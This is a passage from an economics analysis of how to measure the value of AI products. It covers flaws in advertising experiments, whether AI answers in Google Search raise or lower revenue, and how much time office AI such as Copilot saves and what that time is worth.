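Advertisers can't always check a platform's claims with its own testing tools. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz explain in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* that when an advertiser tests two advertisements against each other, the platform's software may show each one to the people most likely to respond to it. The two audiences then differ, so the comparison is no longer random. eBay avoided this by randomising regions, which the platform could not rearrange. Comparable published tests of AI Max, Performance Max or Advantage+ by independent researchers are hard to find, so the evidence for the size of their lifts comes mainly from the companies themselves.

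### Why experiments can mislead

Advertising experiments are especially vulnerable to interference, where treating one group changes what happens to the other. Suppose an advertiser has a fixed budget of $1,000 a day, and Meta uses a new ranking model for half of its users. Each $100 of advertising brings five conversions under the old model and six under the new one, an improvement of 20%. In response, the bidding software moves money towards the users with the new model.

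| | Users with the new model | Users with the old model | Apparent lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $600 | $400 | 50% |
| Conversions | 36 | 20 | 80% |

If everyone had the new model, the advertiser would get 60 conversions a day instead of 50, so the true lift is 20%. Meta's revenue would stay the same, because the advertiser would still spend $1,000. The experiment would greatly exaggerate the effect on both conversions and revenue.

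Platforms can prevent this by splitting each advertiser's budget in advance. With $500 reserved for each group, the example correctly gives 30 conversions against 25 and equal revenue. Min Liu, Jialiang Mao and Kang Kang described this design at LinkedIn in *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2021). The design doesn't capture the revenue from advertisers who later raise their budgets because the advertisements work better, which would be most of the platform's gain. Interference was probably a smaller problem for the online retailer, because the researchers estimate that shoppers who bought something while using the AI were under 3% of its active customers during each test.

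People may also react to something because it is new. The researchers analysed only one day of the marketing experiment and multiplied its effect by 365, which would greatly overstate the annual effect if shoppers stopped noticing the messages after a week. A longer holdout can show whether an effect lasts. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Google's Henning Hohnhold and colleagues, measured how people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones. This work led Google to halve the number of advertisements on mobile search, giving up short-term revenue so that people would keep clicking.

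Testing features one at a time makes it hard to calculate their total effect. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reported three gains at Meta for the third quarter of 2025: nearly 3% more conversions for app advertisements, more than 2% on Instagram from a new ranking model, and a 14% rise in "ads quality" on Facebook. These can't be added or multiplied because they measure different outcomes in different places. PPC Land also reported a 1.6% rise in conversion rates for the first quarter of 2026, but it isn't clear whether the 15.7% announced for the second quarter includes that gain or comes on top of it. A company can measure the total by withholding every new feature from one group of users for, say, six months, and then comparing them with everybody else.

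Companies also choose which results to publish. Google has publicised the clothing retailer Aritzia, which reported an 80% increase in revenue after adopting AI Max, according to Search Engine Land, and Meta's July call featured an Indian clothing brand whose purchases rose 13% with Advantage+. Neither result shows what the average advertiser gains. Selection can mislead even a company's own managers. If they test 100 useless features and launch every one that shows a statistically significant gain, they will launch two or three by luck and expect extra revenue that those features won't produce. Retesting the winners would identify most of these false gains.

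The control group usually uses an older kind of AI. Meta's holdout users still see ads chosen by machine learning, and the retailer's control group used a machine-learning search engine. This is the right comparison for a manager deciding whether to install the latest model, but it measures only a small part of the value of all the AI in the product. Twenty successive improvements of 2% each would raise conversions by 49%, yet each experiment would measure only 2%.

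*The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), by Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix, put the total effect of personalisation and recommendations at more than $1 billion a year, or about 15% of the company's revenue at the time, chiefly because fewer subscribers cancelled. The paper gave no confidence interval or detailed calculation, and the figure is now too old to indicate what current AI is worth. Testing such an estimate directly would also be hard, because the holdout group would have to use Netflix with no personalisation at all, and few companies would give a large group of paying customers a much worse product just to measure the value of personalisation.

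## Does AI in Google Search earn more or less than the search it replaces?

Google has run a holdout test on AI Overviews. In May 2025 it announced that searches with an AI Overview earn as much advertising revenue as the same searches without one. In October 2026 it told investors that queries in AI Mode earn less than ordinary searches. These claims concern different products and use different comparisons, and neither shows what Google's revenue would be with no AI in Search.

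### How advertisements reach AI answers

In AI Mode, unlike an AI Overview, the user reads a written answer instead of a page of links and can then ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2025 and expanded it globally that October (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). By July 2026 it had more than 1 billion monthly users. Its queries are on average three times as long as traditional searches, and one in five includes voice, images or documents.

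Google places advertisements in AI Overviews by looking for commercial needs implied by a complicated question. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Overviews Monetize At Same Rate As Traditional Search* gives the example of someone who asks about airline rules for pets and may also need a pet carrier. In AI Mode, Google shows sponsored product listings and, in the United States, "multi-turn" advertisements that can appear later in a conversation. Google says that people click on the sponsored listings about as often as on unpaid ones, but Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*, notes that Google has given no supporting figures.

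Google showed advertisements in AI Mode only in the United States until late October 2026, when it added ten more countries. Part of the gap in earnings between AI Mode and ordinary search therefore reflects Google's decision not to sell advertising in other countries yet. Suppose a quarter of AI Mode queries come from the United States and earn 80% of the ordinary rate. If AI Mode earns nothing elsewhere, and ordinary searches earn the same everywhere, the worldwide average for AI Mode is only 20% of the ordinary rate. That average could rise a lot as Google sells advertising in more countries, even if the product doesn't change.

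### Google's like-for-like test

Shashi Thakur, who ran Google's search advertising, told reporters that the company's test compares revenue from the same set of queries with and without AI Overviews. Because the test measures total revenue, it accounts for both any drop in ad clicks and any rise in the value of each click.

Comparing the same queries is the right way to find out whether an AI Overview distracts people from the advertisements around it, but it leaves out any change in the number of queries. Thakur said that people search more because of AI Overviews, including for things they might buy. Revenue from those extra searches would add to the measured result, as would revenue from searches that Google would otherwise have lost to rivals. But people who get used to reading an answer and leaving may gradually click on fewer advertisements, and a short test would miss this.

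Google published neither the size of the experiment nor its margin of error. Both matter because, at third-quarter 2026 revenue, a 1% difference across all of Search would be worth about $2.5 billion a year.

Google has not published a similar test for AI Mode. It says that AI Mode queries have lower monetisation than traditional ones, but people may use the two for different things. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning that the person is doing early research and is not yet ready to buy. A question like "which countries are good for a family holiday?" would probably earn little on an ordinary results page too. The average gap between AI Mode and ordinary search therefore probably overstates how much revenue Google loses when someone asks the same question in AI Mode instead.

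### Why did Search revenue growth slow?

Revenue in Alphabet's "Google Search & other" category grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. Growth rose to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and fell back to 17% in the second. In the third quarter it dropped to 12%, with revenue of $63.35 billion, although Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Pichai didn't say what that rate was.

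An analyst on the October 2026 call asked why faster query growth was not producing faster revenue growth. Schindler's answer included the "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode" (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*). But he listed currency first, calling it "the single largest driver" of the slowdown since the second quarter. He also mentioned weaker spending by Asian retailers after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, and the end of a boost from the football World Cup.

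Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quoted an article from The Register, a technology news site, that attributed the slowdown to AI Mode and mentioned no other cause. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, correctly called AI Mode one factor among several.

Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, also attributed the slowdown partly to comparison with a stronger quarter a year earlier. Search revenue had grown 12% in the second quarter of 2025 and 14.5% in the third, so its two-year growth was about 30% to the second quarter of 2026 and 28% to the third. If the two-year rate had stayed at 30%, one-year growth would still have fallen from 17% to about 14%, so the tougher comparison explains roughly three of the five points of slowdown.

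This leaves about two points of the slowdown for everything else. If currency was the largest of the remaining causes, AI Mode accounts for at most about one point, or $0.6 billion in the quarter. If currency was the largest cause of the whole five-point slowdown, AI Mode could account for up to two and a half points, or $1.4 billion. Both limits assume that nothing raised growth over the same period, and they cover only the change since the second quarter. AI Mode was already earning less than ordinary search before then, so its total effect on revenue could be larger.

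### Clicks, prices and queries

Alphabet's quarterly filing with the US securities regulator splits the growth into two parts. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and that the average cost per click rose 4%. Multiplying them gives almost exactly the growth in revenue:

1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12

The match is close because Alphabet defines cost per click as its revenue from clicks divided by the number of clicks. It would be just as close if AI had added billions to Search revenue, subtracted billions, or had no effect.

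The split still shows that the slowdown was in clicks, while the price per click kept rising at about the same rate. Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and cost per click 4%. Clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, so they must have risen by about 12% or 13% in the first half of the year.

This is a little surprising if currency was the main cause. When the dollar gets stronger, a click sold in euros or yen brings in fewer dollars, which should slow the growth in cost per click and leave the number of clicks unchanged. Prices in local currencies probably rose faster in the third quarter and offset the effect. That would happen if the lost clicks were mostly cheap. AI answers to simple questions might have removed those clicks, but so might Asian retailers who stopped advertising low-priced goods in Europe. Alphabet also rounds these figures to whole percentages, so a small change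 in price growth might not show. The filing doesn't have enough detail to distinguish between these explanations, and its count of clicks also includes advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

The monetisation rate is the advertising revenue that Google earns per search. Calculating how it changed requires the growth in queries, which is missing. The table shows how the rate would have changed in the third quarter under three guesses about query growth.

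| If queries grew by | Paid clicks per query | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | down 2% | up 2% |
| 15% | down 6% | down 3% |
| 20% | down 10% | down 7% |

Google's search revenue may have grown even if revenue per query fell. Suppose 100 searches earn $1 each, and AI Mode then leads people to ask 15 extra questions that earn 30 cents each. Revenue per query falls by 9%, but total revenue rises by 4.5%. The lower average is a problem only if some AI Mode questions replaced searches that would have earned $1.

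### How many extra queries would Google need?

Suppose that Google handles Q searches that earn r each. A share s of them then moves to AI answers that earn only a fraction m of the old rate. The average query now earns r(1 − s) + rms, which simplifies to r(1 − s(1 − m)). If the total number of queries grows by g, revenue stays the same when:

(1 + g)(1 − s(1 − m)) = 1

Solving for g gives the break-even condition:

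g = s(1 − m) / (1 − s(1 − m))

If 20% of queries move to AI answers that earn half as much, then s(1 − m) is 0.1 and the required growth, g, is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 11%. This figure depends heavily on both the share of queries that move and how much the AI answers earn relative to the searches they replace.

| Share of queries that moves | AI answers earn 25% | AI answers earn 50% | AI answers earn 75% |
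|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| 40% | 43% | 25% | 11% |

The formula treats the extra queries as a mix of ordinary searches and AI answers in the same proportions as the existing queries. If all the extra queries are AI answers, Google needs more of them to break even. In the main example, Google loses 10 units of revenue when 20 of 100 searches move to AI answers. Each extra AI answer earns half a unit, so Google needs 20 extra queries to break even, rather than 11.

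Schindler told investors that the majority of AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. His claim suggests a simpler test. If 60% of AI Mode queries are incremental, every 100 of them replace 40 ordinary searches, so AI Mode adds revenue if each query earns more than 40% of what an ordinary search earns. In general, if i is the incremental share and an AI Mode query earns m times as much as an ordinary search, AI Mode adds revenue when m is greater than 1 − i. Google has not disclosed either number precisely or explained how it decides that a query is incremental. A follow-up question in a conversation might count as a new query even if the whole conversation replaced a single search.

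AI answers also cost more to produce. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, and Search revenue that year was about $224 billion, so an average search earned at most 4.5 cents. If an AI Mode answer requires the model to read 10,000 tokens of web pages and write 1,000, it costs about 1.1 cents at the 2026 list price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, or a quarter of the revenue from an average search. An AI Mode query would then have to earn 65% of the ordinary rate, rather than 40%, to leave Google's profit unchanged. Google's own cost is probably well below list price and has been falling. Pichai said in April 2026 that the cost of core AI responses had dropped by more than 30% since Google moved them to Gemini 3, and in July that AI Mode responses cost less than at any time since launch.

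### Would the searches have gone to chatbots?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that Google would have kept its ordinary searches without AI answers. People who think AI Mode is costing Google money generally accept this assumption, while those who see it as a defence think many of those searches would have gone to ChatGPT or another chatbot, where Google earns nothing.

Suppose that, of 100 AI Mode queries, 50 are incremental and 50 replace ordinary searches. If an ordinary search earns one unit of revenue and an AI Mode query earns 30% as much, the 100 AI Mode queries earn 30 units, regardless of how many are incremental.

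| Replaced searches that Google would have lost to chatbots anyway | Revenue Google would have kept without AI Mode | Effect of AI Mode on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −20 |
| 40% | 30 | 0 |
| All | 0 | +30 |

The defensive value could be larger than this. Someone who leaves Google for a chatbot because it gives better answers about history may soon also use it to choose a hotel, and hotel searches earn far more. The table counts only the searches that moved to AI Mode, so it leaves out the profitable ones that the same person still makes on Google.

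There is good evidence that people use chatbots for some of the same purposes as search. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to mid-2025. ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week, so about 4.3 billion of them sought information, equal to between 4% and 5% of weekly Google searches. Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's antitrust case over search, wrote in September 2025 that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they had previously looked up with a search engine.

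Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in the same case that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April 2025 for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google responded that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Cue's testimony deserves some caution because Apple wanted the court to let Google keep paying it to be Safari's default search engine, and evidence of strong competition for Google supported that position.

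There is also evidence that Google's users are slow to leave. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, Mehta cited a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. If that were still true, Google could have left AI out of Search and kept most of its advertising revenue. But the study predates ChatGPT, and users may be more willing to leave now than when the alternative was Bing.

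Google's record query growth does not settle the dispute. It could mean that AI Mode stopped people from leaving, or that few had planned to leave and AI Mode simply encouraged everyone to ask more questions. A holdout test, in which some users go without AI Mode for a year or more, could settle it if Google counted everything those users searched for and bought, and how many of them stopped using Google. Google could run this test and may have done so, but outsiders have only its statement that most of the queries are incremental.

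The claim that no searches would have left Google without AI Mode looks too strong, given how many people already ask chatbots for information, and the claim that all of them would have left has even less support. If only some would have left, whether AI Mode raises or lowers Google's revenue depends on how much it earns per query, which was changing quickly at the end of 2026 as Google introduced advertisements in more countries.

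### What users gain and websites lose

Google's revenue also doesn't measure what users gain when the answers save them time. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research randomly assigned people to research products with either a traditional search engine or a tool based on a language model. Those with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong, so greater satisfaction doesn't always mean better answers. The experiment used its own search tool instead of Google's, and Microsoft competes with Google in search.

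The finding about fewer queries also affects the break-even calculation. If one long AI Mode question replaces three ordinary searches, it has to make up for the advertising revenue Google loses from all three.

Websites lose visits when people read the answer on Google's page. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Pew did not randomise who saw a summary. Google tends to show summaries for questions, which people may be able to answer without clicking anyway, so some of the gap would probably exist without the AI.

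Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan estimate in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) that AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. AI Overviews reached English-language searches earlier than searches in some other languages, so they compared English articles with versions of the same articles in languages that did not yet have the feature. This method accounts for changes in a topic's popularity, but if English speakers moved to ChatGPT faster than others, it would wrongly attribute the lost traffic to AI Overviews.

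Google says that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Websites could still be losing many clicks, because Google handles roughly 100 billion searches a week and has not said how many clicks those searches would have produced without the AI. Any estimate of AI search's value to society should include publishers' losses as well as rivals' losses. Google's AI writes many of its answers using publishers' work, so the answers could eventually get worse if these losses leave fewer publishers able to afford to produce the pages that the AI summarises.

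Part of the loss may fall on Google. Google sells advertising on other companies' websites and apps and shares the revenue with them. According to Rijo, people saw 14% fewer of these advertisements in the third quarter of 2026, with growth in apps and a decline in AdSense, the service for websites. Google charged 14% more for each one, and revenue from the business rose 1.4%. Websites could be losing visitors for many reasons besides AI answers, so the decline can't be attributed to them. But if AI answers keep people away from websites that carry Google's advertisements, Search revenue leaves out some of what the answers cost the company, and even a perfect measurement of Search would overstate what they earn.

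## How much is the time saved by AI in office software worth?

Employers that buy AI for email, documents and meetings are mostly paying to save their staff time. The price gives only a minimum for what that time is worth to buyers, so researchers have tried to measure the benefit directly, usually by estimating how many minutes the AI saves. Converting those minutes into money takes several more steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

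### From minutes to money

The usual calculation for one worker is:

yearly value = (minutes saved per day × working days ÷ 60) × share of that time put to useful work × value of an hour of that work

The software seller gets part of this value through the price of the licence, the worker may get some as higher pay or an easier day, and the employer keeps the rest.

The best-known estimate of the time saved comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which reports on a trial across the British civil service. Twelve organisations gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot from October to December 2024. In a survey towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or 95 hours over a year of 220 working days. At $40 an hour, that time is worth about $3,800 a year, and the licence has a list price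 of $360 a year.

At the same wage, $360 pays for nine hours of work, or just under two and a half minutes a day. The licence therefore covers its cost if at least 9.4% of the reported saving is both real and useful. That percentage is the share of the saving that is real multiplied by the share of the real saving that is useful, so moderate doubts about both greatly reduce the estimated value.

| Assumption about the 26 minutes | Useful minutes a day | Yearly value | Value after paying for the licence |
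|---|---|---|---|
| All real, all useful | 26 | $3,810 | $3,450 |
| Half real, half of that useful | 6.5 | $950 | $590 |
| A quarter real, a quarter of that useful | 1.6 | $240 | −$120 |

The purchase would make sense even if the survey overstated the saving tenfold. The survey may be accurate enough for a manager deciding whether to renew the licences, but it is little help to an analyst who wants to know whether the AI is worth $400 or $3,800.

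The size of the gap is also a reason to doubt the 26-minute figure. Few investments return ten dollars for every dollar spent, and employers who believed in such a return would buy Copilot for nearly everyone, but only about 6% of Microsoft 365 seats had it in July 2026. Employers face other costs, such as training and security checks, and some are probably just slow to adopt it. But many presumably think the real saving is far below 26 minutes, or that they would gain little from it.

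### How many minutes does the AI save?

The 26-minute figure comes from a multiple-choice question. Respondents picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. About 17% noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour. No one timed the work, and there was no comparison group.

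The people who answered were also more likely to use Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the average would be 21 minutes per licence. The employer pays for every licence, so this lower figure is the one to compare with the price.

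People can also be badly wrong about how much time they save. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about whether AI slows programmers down today, but it does show that workers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

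The UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025) tried to correct for some of these problems in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*. It gave out 1,000 licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each Copilot task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. In the 300 usable diaries, the department counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot.

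| Task | Hours saved as reported | Hours saved after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying each task's average by how often the task appears in the diaries gives a saving of about 4.6 hours a week per respondent before the adjustments and about 2 hours after them. The lower figure is 24 minutes a day, close to the cross-government result. It could be too low, because the method treats every extra task as worthless when a summary of a missed meeting, for example, may well be useful, or too high, because the time a task would have taken without Copilot is still a guess.

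The diaries probably don't represent the average licence holder either. Only 32% of holders returned a usable diary, and 82% of those came from people who had volunteered for the pilot. Microsoft's usage data showed an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day. If the two-thirds who returned no usable diary saved no time, the average saving would be about 8 minutes a day, and a third of that time would have to go into useful work to cover the price of the licence.

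The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a comparison group, which the other two British evaluations lacked when estimating time savings. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it, adjusted for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The users had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured their work beforehand, so some of the difference may have existed before the trial. The 19 minutes are also hard to interpret. The department describes them as the average saving across eight routine tasks, but reports savings of 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails. If those are daily savings for each task, the total would be much larger than 19 minutes, and probably too large to believe.

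The best evidence on time saved comes from a randomised trial reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The trial covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. The researchers gave some of them access to Copilot and used data from Microsoft's applications to measure how long everyone spent on email, documents and meetings. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email.

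Workers with access to the tool spent 1.3 hours a week less on email, or about 15 minutes a day. This average includes people who ignored the tool. The saving was two hours a week among the 80% who used it in the second half of the trial, and 3.6 hours among regular users. An employer buying licences for a whole office should expect a saving closer to 1.3 hours than to the 3.6 that advertising would feature. At $40 an hour, saving 1.3 hours a week is worth about $2,300 a year if all of that time goes into useful work.

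Even logged data depend on what the researchers count. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's first report on the trial, found that workers with Copilot spent half an hour less a week reading email, which would be worth $880 a year, and finished documents 12% faster. The larger figure of 1.3 hours covers all time in Outlook sessions, including writing. Sessions probably include some short pauses, and workers with Copilot dealt with their email in fewer sessions, so part of the reduction could be in pauses rather than work.

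Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, studied AI chatbots in general, mainly ChatGPT. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Users estimated that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours, or about 12 minutes a day in a 37-hour week. Earlier randomised trials in some of the same occupations had often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the difference to the trials' focus on the occupations with the most to gain and to conditions in most workplaces being less favourable than in an experiment.

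| Study | Comparison group | How researchers measured time | Saving per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | None | Survey estimates | 26 minutes |
| Department for Business and Trade | None for the diaries | Estimates in diaries | About 24 minutes after adjustments |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Non-users, not random | Survey estimates | 19 minutes, possibly per task |
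| Dillon and colleagues | Random | Software logs | About 15 minutes, email only |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | None for time savings | Survey estimates | About 12 minutes |

All of these studies tested tools from 2023 to early 2025. Copilot can now carry out multi-step tasks, but large trials of how much time that saves are not yet available.

### What happens to the saved time?

Dillon and colleagues could see that people spent less time on email, but not what they did instead. Regular Copilot users replied to about as many emails as before, finished about as many documents and spent as long in meetings. They gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", but this counts any block of at least half an hour without Outlook activity, so it tends to rise whenever people spend less time on email, whether they use the time to write an important report or to read the news.

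Nearly a quarter of the time saved, 0.3 of the 1.3 hours, was outside normal working hours. Fewer evening emails benefit a salaried worker but don't give the employer any more working time. That leaves the employer with about one hour a week, worth $1,750 a year, which covers the price of the licence if at least a fifth of it goes into useful work.

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. But surveys can't show whether those other tasks were worth doing. The Government Digital Service said it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved. In interviews with the Department for Business and Trade, some people said they did more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, although it collected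 little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

Scattered minutes are also hard for an employer to use. If 30 people each save 15 minutes a day, the total is seven and a half hours, about one full-time job. But the employer can't cut a job or give someone a new project unless it reassigns work among them, which takes planning and may annoy them. Otherwise, each person has a slightly easier day.

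AI also creates work, some of it for people who don't use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that actively promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with 8% elsewhere. Around 35% of the new tasks involved checking the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A survey that asks users how much time they save will miss this extra work.

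### Quality changes the value of an hour

Time savings are worth less if the work gets worse, and they can understate the benefit if the work gets better. The Department for Business and Trade watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, then had an analyst score the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without |
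|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The groups were far too small for these figures to be reliable, but they show why counting only minutes is misleading. Slides took less time with Copilot, but they scored 1.5 for accuracy, against a perfect 5 without it, so someone would have had to fix them. Emails took about the same time with Copilot but were better, so counting only minutes would make it look like a waste of money for email. People had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in the observed tasks Copilot users were slower at it and did it worse.

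Larger experiments often find that quality improves. Rinehart summarises one by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in which 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that people with AI worked 25% faster on 18 business tasks that suited it. On another task, chosen to be too hard for the AI, they were 19% less likely to get the right answer than people without it. The value of office AI therefore depends partly on whether workers can tell which tasks to give it. Giving people a short overview of how to use the tool improved their results.

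### Gains that depend on reorganising work

Copilot had no detectable effect on meeting time, even though people used it most often in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. This may be because workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference in the effects for people with more colleagues who had Copilot. However, even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole team has the tool.

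Managers may get more from AI by changing who does what. Rinehart describes a randomised trial at the National Bank of Slovakia, where AI was most useful for non-routine tasks, while staff in routine jobs had some of the largest individual gains. In a simulation, moving staff to the tasks where AI helped them most raised the bank's total output by over 7%, but the bank did not move anyone in the trial.

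A 2026 working paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, which Rinehart also reviews, looked for effects in the results of more than 12,000 European and American firms. Productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so the researchers estimated its effect in Europe using the adoption rates of similar American firms. Adoption raised output per worker by 4%, and the effect was larger at firms that spent more on software and staff training. Small firms saw no significant gain. The 4% covers AI of many kinds, and some of it may be business that adopters won from rivals, so it can't be read as the value of an office assistant. (Spending on training and reorganisation also counts as a cost now and brings benefits later, which makes early gains look smaller than they are.)

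### Who keeps the gain?

If workers' time becomes more valuable, employers might pay them more. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this by linking workers' survey answers to official Danish records of pay and hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged their use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups' pay had changed since then, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no effect on pay or hours by December 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

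The 2025 version of the paper estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. In the example of 26 minutes saved a day, the worker would get $110 to $270 a year, Microsoft would get $360 at list price, and the employer would keep about $3,200 to $3,300.

However, it is hard to tell from the data how much employers gained. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment or their total wage bill compared with those that didn't. Any gain must therefore have come from producing more or better work, which Humlum and Vestergaard could not check because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022. Employers may have gained a lot, or the time savings may have been too small or too poorly used to matter.

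The clearest change in the records was in who moved to a new occupation. By the end of 2024, chatbot users were working more hours than non-users in occupations they had newly entered, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job on average. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. AI may have helped them learn unfamiliar work, or people learning a new job may have found chatbots more useful. So far, too few people have switched to affect average earnings.

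### From one office to the whole economy

Economists often scale up from tasks to the economy using a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form, Hulten's theorem says:

economy-wide productivity gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose a company spends $5 of every $100 of its costs on handling email, and AI makes email 20% cheaper. The company can now produce the same output for $99, a gain of 1% (5% × 20%). It could gain a little more by shifting spending towards email, but the extra gain from a small shift is close to zero if the company had already chosen the best mix of activities. The same reasoning applies to an economy in which competition leads firms to use their resources efficiently.

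Daron Acemoglu applied this formula to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that about 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI, and that it would be profitable to use AI in about 23% of those within ten years. The share of output affected is therefore 4.6%. For the cost saving, he averaged the 40% that Noy and Zhang found for writing and the 14% gain that Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found among customer support staff, which gives 27%. That is a saving in labour, which makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%:

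4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the gain over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% to allow for AI reaching harder tasks later.

The Danish survey allows a rough check. Suppose that people who use chatbots at work earn 30% of all wages, that wages make up 60% of the economy, and that users save 2.8% of their hours. If all that time went into equally valuable work, output would rise by 0.3 × 0.6 × 2.8%, or 0.5%. The tools available in 2024 would already have produced three-quarters of the gain that Acemoglu expects over a decade. Either his estimate is too low or much of the time people report saving never turns into output. The absence of any effect on pay or hours fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

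Several economists have used the same formula and reached much higher figures. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), replaced Acemoglu's inputs with others from the research literature and found gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small disagreements about each one can explain gaps of this size. Doubling each of the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the cost saving would raise Acemoglu's result eightfold, to about 0.5 points a year.

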